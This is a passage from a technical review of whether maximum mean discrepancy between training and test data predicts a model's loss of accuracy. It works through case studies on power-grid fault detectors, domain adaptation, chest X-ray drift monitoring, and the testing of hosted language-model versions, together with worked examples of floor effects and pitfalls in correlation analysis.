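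The paper's own measure is the MMD between the candidate dataset and a sample representing the subject. Its correlation with performance, averaged over models, was the strongest of any measure in four of the six subjects. It was also the only measure with a correlation above 0.70 in all of mathematics, science and medicine. No measure worked well for finance or law.

This is encouraging for using MMD to choose training data. But some candidate datasets were on the test's subject and others were not, so part of the correlation may reflect differences in subject. For example, mathematics problems are better preparation for a mathematics test than general conversation is. Choosing among several mathematics datasets is harder, because they could have similar MMDs and differ mainly in how many of their answers are correct. Because the target was fixed, the results also provide little evidence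 about how one trained model will perform on several new targets.

Work on detecting AI-written text comes closer to the full design, though without MMD. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trains a detector on one language model's writing and tests it on another's. It measures the similarity of the two models' texts by the error rate of a classifier trained to tell them apart, which is closely related to the proxy A-distance. Detectors did better on language models whose writing was harder to distinguish from the training model's, with a correlation of 0.755.

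*Detecting the Machine* found negative correlations instead. Its Fréchet distances correlated at −0.37 and −0.32 with the loss of performance on its two datasets, so more distant language models were, if anything, easier to detect. Neither correlation was statistically significant, even with the 25 points treated as independent. There was also very little loss to predict on the first dataset, where the detectors' chance of ranking an AI-written text above a human one changed by less than 9 percentage points in every listed case and sometimes improved.

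*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) predicts how fine-tuning a language model on mathematics problems changes its scores in other subjects. Its predictor measures changes in features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. Across three language models, the predictor's correlations with the actual score changes ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. These are higher than most of the MMD correlations of Kashyap and colleagues, but the figures are not directly comparable because those correlations are with the gap between a model's source and target scores rather than with a change caused by training.

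## When a larger discrepancy does not mean more errors

In most of the studies so far, a larger MMD went with more errors, even where the relation was weak. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues found the opposite for one kind of error, false alarms. When they moved fault detectors around a power network, the moves that caused more false alarms tended to have a smaller MMD.

### Fault detectors on a power network

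A protection relay measures voltage and current at one point in a power grid and disconnects equipment when something goes wrong. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues simulated a 110-kilovolt grid with eight relays on its transmission lines. For each relay, they trained a small network to detect faults anywhere in the grid from 50 milliseconds of local measurements. They set each detector's alarm threshold using data from its own relay and kept that threshold when they tested the detector at the other seven.

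Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% at a detector's own relay to 67.5% over the 56 transfers, but the mix of errors changed much more. False alarms rose from 8.8% to 34.1% of fault-free windows, while missed faults fell from 39.9% to 31.8% of all faults.

Location explains much of this. The relays sit at three buses, the junctions where lines meet. The last column below combines the two error rates, given that 68% of the windows contain a fault.

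| Transfer | Pairs | False alarms | Missed faults | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one bus group | 16 | 9.6% | 38.5% | 70.7% |
| Between Bus 1 and Bus 3 | 8 | 13.2% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
| From Bus 2 to Bus 1 or 3 | 16 | 67.0% | 16.6% | 67.3% |
| From Bus 1 or 3 to Bus 2 | 16 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |

The transfers with the most false alarms are not the least accurate, because they also miss the fewest faults.

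To measure the shift, the researchers took the 128 features before the output for 150 fault windows and 150 fault-free windows from each relay. They computed the squared MMD for each class with a Gaussian kernel and correlated it with that class's error rate.

| Comparison over 56 pairs | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| MMD between fault-free windows, and false alarms | −0.384 | −0.190 |
| MMD between fault windows, and missed faults | 0.349 | 0.045 |

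The first row shows a weak reversal. Its Pearson correlation of −0.384 corresponds to an R² of 0.15, and its rank correlation is closer to zero, so a few extreme pairs may account for much of the reversal. The second row has the expected sign, but its rank correlation is practically zero.

Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues treat all four numbers as descriptive. The numbers come from one of five training runs, and the 56 pairs share detectors and test data. Treating the pairs as independent would give −0.384 a p-value of about 0.003, which would be badly misleading. The bandwidth is the median distance between source features, so each of the eight detectors also has its own kernel.

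Differences in scale between the detectors' feature spaces could make the pooled correlation negative even if MMD rose with false alarms for every detector. This could happen if the detectors from Bus 2, which raise the most false alarms elsewhere, had feature spaces in which every MMD is small. Computing the correlation separately for each detector, across its seven transfers, would check this, but the published figures pool all eight detectors.

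The result also provides little evidence about whether MMD can predict accuracy without labels. Separating the target windows by class requires labels, so a grid operator could not compute this version of MMD at a new relay. The transfers also rank differently by false alarms than by accuracy, so a negative correlation between MMD and false alarms doesn't imply that accuracy rises with MMD.

### Can a failing network lower the discrepancy?

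Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a mechanism for the reversal. A detector that wrongly flags most fault-free windows at a new relay may be mapping them all into a compact region of its feature space, which could lower MMD even though the detector is failing.

Networks sometimes compress the features of unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs moved further from the training data, their features shrank in the later layers and the network's outputs drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training data. The pattern held on eight datasets, with exceptions such as images deliberately altered to fool the network. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution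 Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) shows the same shrinkage in a two-feature classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which mapped photographs of house numbers to points near the origin.

Whether compression lowers MMD is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there is one feature, its source distribution is a standard normal, and $\sigma=1$. If every target input collapses onto a single point $c$, then

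$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}+1-\sqrt2\,e^{-c^2/4}.$$

If the target instead keeps the same spread as the source and its centre moves to $c$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\left(1-e^{-c^2/6}\right).$$

Suppose these are the features of fault-free relay windows, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the feature exceeds 1.35. It then raises false alarms on 8.9% of source windows, about the same rate as the real detectors.

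| Target features | Squared MMD | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 0 | 9% |
| Collapsed onto 0, the source mean | 0.163 | 0% |
| Collapsed onto 1.5 | 0.772 | 100% |
| Source spread, centred on 3 | 0.897 | 95% |
| Source spread, centred on −3 | 0.897 | 0% |
| Collapsed onto 3 | 1.428 | 100% |

A collapsed target can have a much smaller squared MMD than a spread-out one (0.163 versus 0.897 in this example) if it lies near the source features. The collapse itself raises MMD, because it makes the target inputs identical and so increases the average similarity within the target from 0.577 to 1. With the centre fixed at 3, collapsing the target raises the squared MMD from 0.897 to 1.428. In this example, the collapsed target stays below 0.897 only if it is within about 1.7 of the source mean.

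The proposed explanation can hold only under narrow conditions. Collapse onto the source mean causes no false alarms. The compact region must lie between 1.35 and 1.7, just past the alarm threshold, to produce both false alarms and an MMD below 0.897.

The researchers chose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For a well-calibrated detector, this threshold is a fault probability equal to the overall share of faults, 68%. If the outputs behaved as Kang and colleagues describe, they would drift towards this same value. Windows from an unfamiliar relay could then cluster around the threshold, where a small offset would move nearly all of them to one side.

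It isn't clear that these detectors behave that way, though. They take raw measurements and have no normalisation layers. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), such layers are one reason networks settle on a constant, and other networks may continue the last linear trend, so their outputs grow without limit. Measuring the average similarity within each target sample would show directly whether the windows had bunched together.

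The negative correlation could also have a simpler explanation. In the table, moving the features to 3 or to −3 gives the same MMD, but only the move to 3 causes false alarms. If the relays with the largest MMD happened to shift away from the alarm threshold, the correlation would be negative without any collapse. The relationship between MMD and errors reversed for a related reason in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, because MMD measures how far the features have moved and does not account for where the decision boundary is.

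Collapse is a more serious problem when MMD is computed over all the inputs together, as it has to be at deployment. If faulty and fault-free windows both collapse onto the source mean, the network makes the same prediction for every window. The squared MMD would still be only 0.163 in this example, well below that of many harmless shifts.

### Networks trained to make the discrepancy small

A network can also learn to keep MMD low. Many methods for adapting a classifier to new data add MMD to the quantity that training minimises:

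$$\text{loss}=\text{task loss on labelled source data}+\beta\cdot\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{source features},\text{target features}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The target data need no labels. The idea comes from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Training reduces the source error and the divergence, in the hope that $\lambda$, the lowest combined error of any one classifier, stays small.

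Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show why that hope can fail. A network that gives every input the same features has an MMD of exactly zero and is useless. That case is easy to spot because source accuracy collapses too, so they built a second example in which source accuracy is perfect:

1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0. Those above −0.5 belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0.
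2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Those below 1.5 belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0.
3. One simple rule, "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", is right on every input from both distributions.
4. Now let the network compute the feature $z=x+1$ for source inputs and $z=x-1$ for target inputs. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the MMD is zero.
5. In the source, class 1 is the upper half of the features. In the target, it is the lower half.

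Any classifier that uses only $z$ is now right about a given value of $z$ in one distribution and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 100%. A network with 2% source error has 98% target error. The transformation raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The source and target labels agreed on the original inputs, but training has created a concept shift in the feature space.

The loss function can't prevent this. Suppose the network computes $z=2-x$ for target inputs instead. The features are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but now class 1 is the upper half in both distributions and the target error is zero. The two networks have the same source error and the same MMD, but the first is wrong on every target input. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the more general point that the observed data may not be enough to distinguish the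 best case from the worst. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another example, in which matching the features makes a classifier worse than guessing even though ordinary training on the source would have worked on the target.

These examples are contrived, but Zhao and colleagues also identify a common situation in which alignment has to cause errors. If the class frequencies differ between source and target, then

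$$\epsilon_p+\epsilon_q\ge\tfrac12\left(d_Y-d_Z\right)^2,$$

where $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_q$ are the source and target error, and $d_Y$ and $d_Z$ are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two label distributions and between the two feature distributions. (The bound applies when $d_Y$ is at least $d_Z$.) Perfect alignment makes $d_Z$ zero. If half the patches contain tumour at the old hospital and a tenth do at the new one, $d_Y$ is 0.383 and the two errors must add up to at least 7%.

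The true minimum in this case is much higher. With identical features, the network labels the same share of patches "tumour" at both hospitals. Its error rate at each hospital is at least the difference between that share and the share that actually are tumour, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. If the network is 97% accurate at the old hospital, it misclassifies at least 37% of the patches at the new one, even though the MMD is zero.

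Zhao and colleagues trained networks on three digit datasets with different class frequencies, aiming to prevent a domain classifier from distinguishing source from target data. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but training for too long can lower target accuracy for other reasons, and the method used a domain classifier instead of MMD.

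Minimising MMD often helps. Ouyang and Key (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization*, used this method to predict bicycle rentals, and the typical error on shifted test data fell from 116.2 to 107.7. On a fraud-detection dataset, the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. Such training can improve a network and still make MMD a poor warning of accuracy loss. A low MMD is normally at least some evidence that the new data resemble the old, but after a network has been trained to reduce the discrepancy, it mainly shows that the optimisation worked. This may be why MMD lost much of its predictive value for the networks that Vedantam and colleagues trained with Deep CORAL.

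Measuring MMD on the raw inputs doesn't solve the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' example, this MMD is large whichever transformation the network has learned, but accuracy falls with only one of the two. A few labelled target inputs would show whether it had fallen.

### Significant shifts and harmful shifts

MMD can also mislead an analyst who looks only at its statistical significance. The threshold for significance shrinks as the samples grow, while the true MMD stays the same, so with enough data a permutation test will flag any real difference.

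In the one-feature example, suppose the target keeps its spread and shifts by only 0.1. The true squared MMD is then 0.0019. With 100 inputs in each sample, the unbiased estimate must exceed about 0.015 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test will usually miss the shift. With 10,000 in each, the threshold is about 0.00015, and the test will almost always detect it. The shift raises the detector's false-alarm rate from 8.9% to 10.6%. A shift of 0.1 in the other direction is equally significant but lowers the false-alarm rate to 7.4%.

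In the main early study of these tests on neural networks, from 2018, Rabanser and colleagues altered the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class, and recorded how often each test detected a shift. MMD worked best when an untrained network first compressed each image to 32 numbers. With 10 target images, this version detected 11% of the small shifts and 34% of the large ones. With 1,000 images, it detected 33% and 93%.

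Because many shifts are harmless, Rabanser and colleagues also propose a way to check for harm. They train a domain classifier, take the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target, and have someone label those. If the original classifier gets them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. By this check, the slanted sixes in MNIST were harmless. The check required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. But the selected inputs are the most unusual ones, so accuracy on them could be lower than on the target as a whole.

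A p-value indicates little about how much accuracy a classifier loses. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy drift detector on CIFAR-10*, a tutorial for the software package Alibi Detect, runs the test on four corruptions at their highest severity, with 5,000 reference images and 10,000 corrupted ones. A change of brightness lowers the classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 89.1% and noise lowers it to 22.1%, but the printed p-value is 0.000 for both.

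### Chest X-rays

An MMD test can also detect a shift in real hospital data when a network's performance has barely changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. It used a network to detect 14 kinds of abnormality, and an MMD test to compare recent images with earlier ones, based on image features and the network's outputs. The test detected the change when COVID-19 arrived, with some delay, but the network's AUROC, the chance that it ranks an image with an abnormality above one without, stayed roughly the same.

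Kore and colleagues also created shifts by adding patients of one type. The test detected the shift with an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but only with an extra 30% of patients over 65. When they added male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500 images, but it fell below 0.05 with samples of 4,000 once the increase reached 40%.

The pandemic may have done harm even though the AUROC stayed stable. The AUROC is an average over abnormalities, and when the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3% while scores for single abnormalities moved more. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold at which the network reports a finding. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and that software may have become less reliable as the reports changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor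 both inputs and performance, and treat a detected shift as a reason to check the network again.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed shifts that could not cause harm. A network's output layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights. Two networks for reading chest X-rays have 1,024 features but only 18 outputs, so the features can move in many directions without affecting any output. The researchers moved the features of 2,000 X-rays in such a direction, by three different amounts in each network. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error.

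MMD on the features, compressed to 64 dimensions, raised an alarm in all six cases, while MMD on the five monitored outputs raised none. The size of the feature MMD was no more informative than the alarm. Within each network, these harmless shifts ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of 30 ordinary image corruptions, so ranking all the shifts by feature MMD would have put some completely harmless ones near the top.

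For a typical real corruption in this study, about 13% of the squared change in the features was in directions that affected the five outputs, about 26 times the share expected from a random direction. The other 87% had no effect on the outputs.

The researchers then tried to predict the harm from the corruptions, measured mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They fitted a line on nine types of corruption in one network and tested it on the tenth type in the other.

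| Signal | Error for Brier score | Relative error for AUROC | Relative error for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm of the other corruptions | 0.0148 | 1 | 1 |
| MMD on features | 0.0164 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| MMD on predicted probabilities | 0.0126 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in average predicted probabilities | 0.0068 | 1.63 | 1.74 |

MMD on features predicted harm to the Brier score slightly less accurately than assuming average harm in every case. For AUROC and for F1, a score that balances missed findings against false ones, it had the lowest prediction error of all nine signals in the study. The signal that did best on the Brier score did badly on both. Whether feature MMD looks useful therefore depends on which performance metric a study uses.

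The AUROC and F1 comparisons were not planned in advance and had no significance tests, and both networks missed the quality standard that Badea and colleagues had set beforehand. The fitted line also had to carry over from one network's feature space to another's, a harder test than most users of MMD would face. These limitations don't affect the alarms on harmless shifts, which follow from linear algebra. The researchers also reproduced those alarms with two other networks that did meet the standard.

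## When the model already performs poorly

A network that already performs poorly has little accuracy to lose under a shift. In a ten-class task with equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network with a source accuracy of 92% can lose 82 points before it does no better than guessing. A network with a source accuracy of 15% can lose only 5, so a moderate shift and a huge one lower its accuracy by almost the same amount.

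This is called a floor effect. A network reaches the floor when its answers no longer depend on the input. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this happens to tabular networks far from the training data, where the outputs approach a constant. Kang and colleagues also saw outputs approach a constant in their experiments. Such a network gives every input the same answer, so its accuracy equals the share of inputs in that class. That is 10% in the balanced task, but 90% for a network that always answers "healthy" at a hospital where one patch in ten contains tumour. Accuracy can fall below the floor, as it did on ImageNet-A, but only if the errors are systematic.

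### When both curves flatten

With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD cannot exceed the sum of the average similarity within the source sample and the average similarity within the target sample. This sum is below the theoretical maximum of 2 because the points within each sample differ from one another. *Kernel Trace Distance* (2025) illustrates this with two normal distributions of variance 1 and a bandwidth of 1. The limit is then 1.155, however far apart the distributions are. If the target's standard deviation were five times the source's, the limit would be 0.72.

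In the following invented example, two networks use the same single feature, and each unit of shift halves their accuracy above chance.

| Shift in the mean | Squared MMD | Accuracy, 92% on source | Accuracy, 15% on source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.562 | 30.5% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 0.897 | 20.3% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 1.137 | 12.6% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1.155 | 10.1% | 10.0% |

The shift doubles between the last two rows, but neither MMD nor accuracy changes much. Even so, the Pearson correlation between squared MMD and accuracy loss is 0.99 for both networks. Shrinking all the losses by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so the floor alone doesn't weaken it.

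The weak network's problem is sampling error. If each test set has 200 images of its own, the network's measured accuracy is typically off by about 2 points, while its true accuracy loss varies by only 2.5 points between the mildest and most severe shifts. The measured correlation between MMD and accuracy loss would then average about 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the strong network. With 10,000 images per test set, the weak network's correlation would be about 0.95. A low correlation for a weak network may therefore mean only that the test sets were too small.

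Pooling the two networks causes a different problem. The same MMD corresponds to an accuracy loss of 41 points for one network and 2.5 points for the other, and the correlation over all ten data points is only 0.24, even with exact accuracies.

A wider bandwidth keeps MMD from reaching its ceiling but weakens its correlation with accuracy loss. With $\sigma=10$, the squared MMD rises from 0.228 to 0.767 between the last two rows, but the correlation drops from 0.99 to 0.67 because MMD keeps growing after the loss has levelled off. The Spearman correlation is 1 at either bandwidth. A wide bandwidth also discards most information about differences in covariance. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) shows that as $\sigma$ grows, the squared MMD approaches the squared distance between the two means divided by $\sigma^2$.

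### Many ways to be wrong

The clearest documented case of a large MMD with little difference in accuracy comes from language models. Companies that sell access to a published model sometimes alter it, for example by storing its weights at lower precision to save money, and customers can't see this directly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check whether a service's answers have the same distribution as the published model's. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 failed the check.

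They also tested whether MMD tracks differences in accuracy, using 20 problems from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that software can mark automatically. Across pairs of versions, MMD explained about 39% of the variance in the absolute difference in accuracy (R² = 0.392, a correlation of about 0.63).

Several pairs had a high MMD but almost the same accuracy, often below 10% for both versions. In the most extreme case, one company's version of a Llama model wrote incorrect code, while a version compressed to four bits produced nonsense such as the word "simulation" followed by a string of exclamation marks. Both versions fail nearly every task, but the MMD is large because, as Gao and colleagues explain, wrong answers can be very different from each other. The paper does not report R² without these pairs, so it isn't clear how much stronger the relation would be among versions that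 can do the tasks.

A kernel whose only feature is whether an answer passes the automatic check would remove these exceptions. The squared MMD for each prompt would then be the squared difference in pass rates, so two versions that always fail would have an MMD of zero. But this kernel requires the correct answers, and an analyst who had those could measure accuracy directly instead of predicting it.

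This experiment compares the outputs of two models on the same prompts, while the hospital compares one network's features on two sets of inputs. The R² of 0.392 therefore does not measure how well MMD between training and test features predicts accuracy loss.

Two parts of the reasoning do apply to the hospital. First, if two accuracies are both below 10%, they differ by less than 10 points, whatever the distance between the samples. Second, samples can keep moving apart after performance has stopped falling. An image classifier that is already guessing on very noisy images may produce quite different features on even noisier ones. The features could also collapse and become more similar, as Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues suggested for their fault detectors.

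### Distance estimators at high error

For classifiers, Xie and colleagues report that methods based on distribution difference tend to fail when classification error is high. The scatter plots behind this claim, for a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, show the Fréchet distance and ProjNorm rather than MMD, so they are not direct evidence against MMD. ProjNorm fine-tunes the network separately on training and test data and measures how far apart the two resulting sets of weights are.

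Both distances still ranked the corrupted test sets very well, with Spearman correlations of 0.964 for the Fréchet distance and 0.989 for ProjNorm. The Fréchet distance's lower R², 0.858, suggests that error still mostly rises with the distance, but not in a straight line. The wide-bandwidth example behaved the same way, and the Fréchet distance also has no upper limit. Fitting a curve instead of a line might therefore fix much of the problem, although a high rank correlation over all the test sets doesn't guarantee a good ranking among those where the model performs worst.

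The accuracy floor is probably not the cause. The errors in these plots reach about 70%, and guessing would give 90%, so the network's accuracy could still have fallen further.

Methods that work without labels don't necessarily fail when error is high. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024) proposes a score based on the network's outputs and reports that it stays linearly related to accuracy on corrupted ImageNet data, even when accuracy is below 20%. But 20% is still far above chance on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives about 0.1%. It would be close to chance on CIFAR-10, where guessing among 10 classes gives about 10%.

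Shifts that lower accuracy can also change the features in different ways. Corruptions tend to move the predicted classes closer together in feature space, but Xie and colleagues found that images deliberately altered to fool the network moved them further apart while accuracy fell. Their score had worked very well on corruptions, but on these images it gave worse estimates than average confidence did.

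### Weak models on their own data

No published study seems to have tested directly whether MMD still correlates with accuracy loss when source accuracy is low. The 12,000 networks of Vedantam and colleagues could probably help answer this, since random training settings usually produce some poor networks, but the published correlations average over good and poor networks.

The closest case is Ruiz and colleagues' robot policy, whose lowest possible success rate is zero. The table shows the policy's average success rate on altered scenes just after it learned each task, and the share of that success it lost as it learned later tasks. The shares are approximate because the averages cover slightly different tasks.

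| Group of tasks | Success on altered scenes | Later fall | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52% | 40 points | 77% |
| Object | 64% | 48 points | 75% |
| Goal | 47% | 42 points | 89% |
| LIBERO-10 | 18% | 16 points | 89% |

LIBERO-10 lost by far the fewest points, but it is tied for the largest loss as a share of what the policy could lose. A distance that correctly identified LIBERO-10 as badly affected would therefore correlate poorly with points lost. Most success rates in both Goal and LIBERO-10 reached zero, so no measure of success could have followed the MMD patterns described earlier.

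The low starting point in LIBERO-10 came mostly from the altered scenes. On familiar scenes, the policy succeeded 56% of the time, the lowest rate of the four groups but well above zero. On altered scenes, its success rate fell by 38 points, more than in any other group. A mediocre model can therefore still get much worse, and the floor of zero limits the drop only when the success rate is already close to it.

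Fourel and colleagues measured prediction error on a regression task for concrete. That error can keep growing, whereas a classifier's accuracy levels off near chance, so the high correlations in their study provide no evidence about classifiers that are close to guessing.

Work on other predictors supports the view that a relation is harder to detect when accuracies span a narrow range. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, trained a second model to predict a text classifier's mistakes and used it to rank product categories by accuracy. They then artificially widened the range of true accuracies, starting with perfect predictions in one category and adding more errors to each subsequent one. The rank correlations rose as the range widened.

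The predictor's scores can also be too low to vary much. *AnchorScore* (2026) uses image models to predict which classes are hard for a large multimodal model to label. One comparison network averaged only 12.5% accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that a predictor with so little range could not have shown a correlation even if one existed.

### Accuracy above chance

One remedy is to measure the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

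$$\text{relative loss}=\frac{a_p-a_q}{a_p-c},$$

where $a_p$ and $a_q$ are source and target accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Only the division matters when all the networks perform the same task, since subtracting the same $c$ from every accuracy leaves the correlations unchanged. In the invented example, the relative loss is the same for both networks at every shift, and the pooled correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.99. (The example is favourable because it assumes that a shift removes the same share from every network. Real networks also have different feature spaces, so their MMDs would differ.)

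Dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. With 200 test images, an error of 2 points in target accuracy changes the strong network's relative loss by about 2 percentage points, but the weak network's by 40. Relative loss is close to meaningless for a network whose source accuracy is barely above chance.

Rescaling also can't recover differences that the test did not measure. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this at the opposite end of the scale, using simulated exams that become too easy for the people taking them. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the rank correlation for the top fifth fell from 0.545 to 0.276. It fell about as much on a scale designed with fixed limits, from 0.537 to 0.281, because people who answer every question correctly have identical data. For a classifier near chance, larger test sets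 are a more reliable remedy than rescaling because they reduce the sampling error.

### Adding source accuracy

Another remedy is to use source accuracy alongside MMD. *Accuracy on the Line* found that source accuracy correlates strongly with target accuracy across many models and shifts, although the correlation was weaker for the tumour patches from several hospitals.

Adding source accuracy to a regression does not account for the floor at chance accuracy. In the invented example, a regression of accuracy loss on squared MMD and source accuracy has an R² of 0.955, mostly because the two networks differ so much. But it gives MMD the same slope for both networks. For the weak one, which is only 5 points above chance, it predicts a gain of 9 points at the mildest shift and a loss of 12 at the most severe. Multiplying a function of MMD by $a_p-c$ works much better, because the slope is then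 smaller for networks closer to chance.

Using source accuracy to predict accuracy loss also creates a spurious correlation, because good luck on the source test set raises both a network's measured source accuracy and its measured loss. Likewise, networks selected for low measured source accuracy will include some that were unlucky, and their losses will look too small. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a similar effect in comparisons of language models, where questions with low initial accuracy mostly improved and questions with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. Splitting the source test set avoids the problem if accuracy on one half is used as the predictor and accuracy on the other half is used to calculate the loss.

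### Leaving points out

If points near the floor carry little information, researchers can reasonably check the correlation without them. But if they choose which points to drop after seeing the plot, they will tend to drop the ones that don't fit. They will remove a test set with a high MMD and a small accuracy loss as a floor effect, but keep one that lies on the line even though the model is equally inaccurate on it.

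Removing points that don't fit the expected trend can create a correlation where there is none. Suppose MMD and accuracy loss are unrelated and both normally distributed. A researcher puts them on the same scale and removes the tenth of the points furthest from an upward diagonal line. The correlation among the rest is then about 0.23. Removing a quarter instead raises it to about 0.46. If the researcher started with 40 test sets, an ordinary significance test on the remaining 30 would give a p-value of about 0.01.

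Gao and colleagues avoided this by keeping the pairs with low accuracy in their plot and marking them in grey. A study can also report the correlation with and without such pairs, using a cutoff chosen before looking at the results, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on excluding them.

The cutoff should preferably depend on source accuracy, because a hospital can't measure target accuracy on unlabelled slides. It can check whether its classifier is at least, say, 20 points above chance on the original data, and ignore MMD-based estimates if it isn't. A cutoff on target accuracy would also exclude from the correlation the hospitals that most need a warning, those where the classifier has failed completely.
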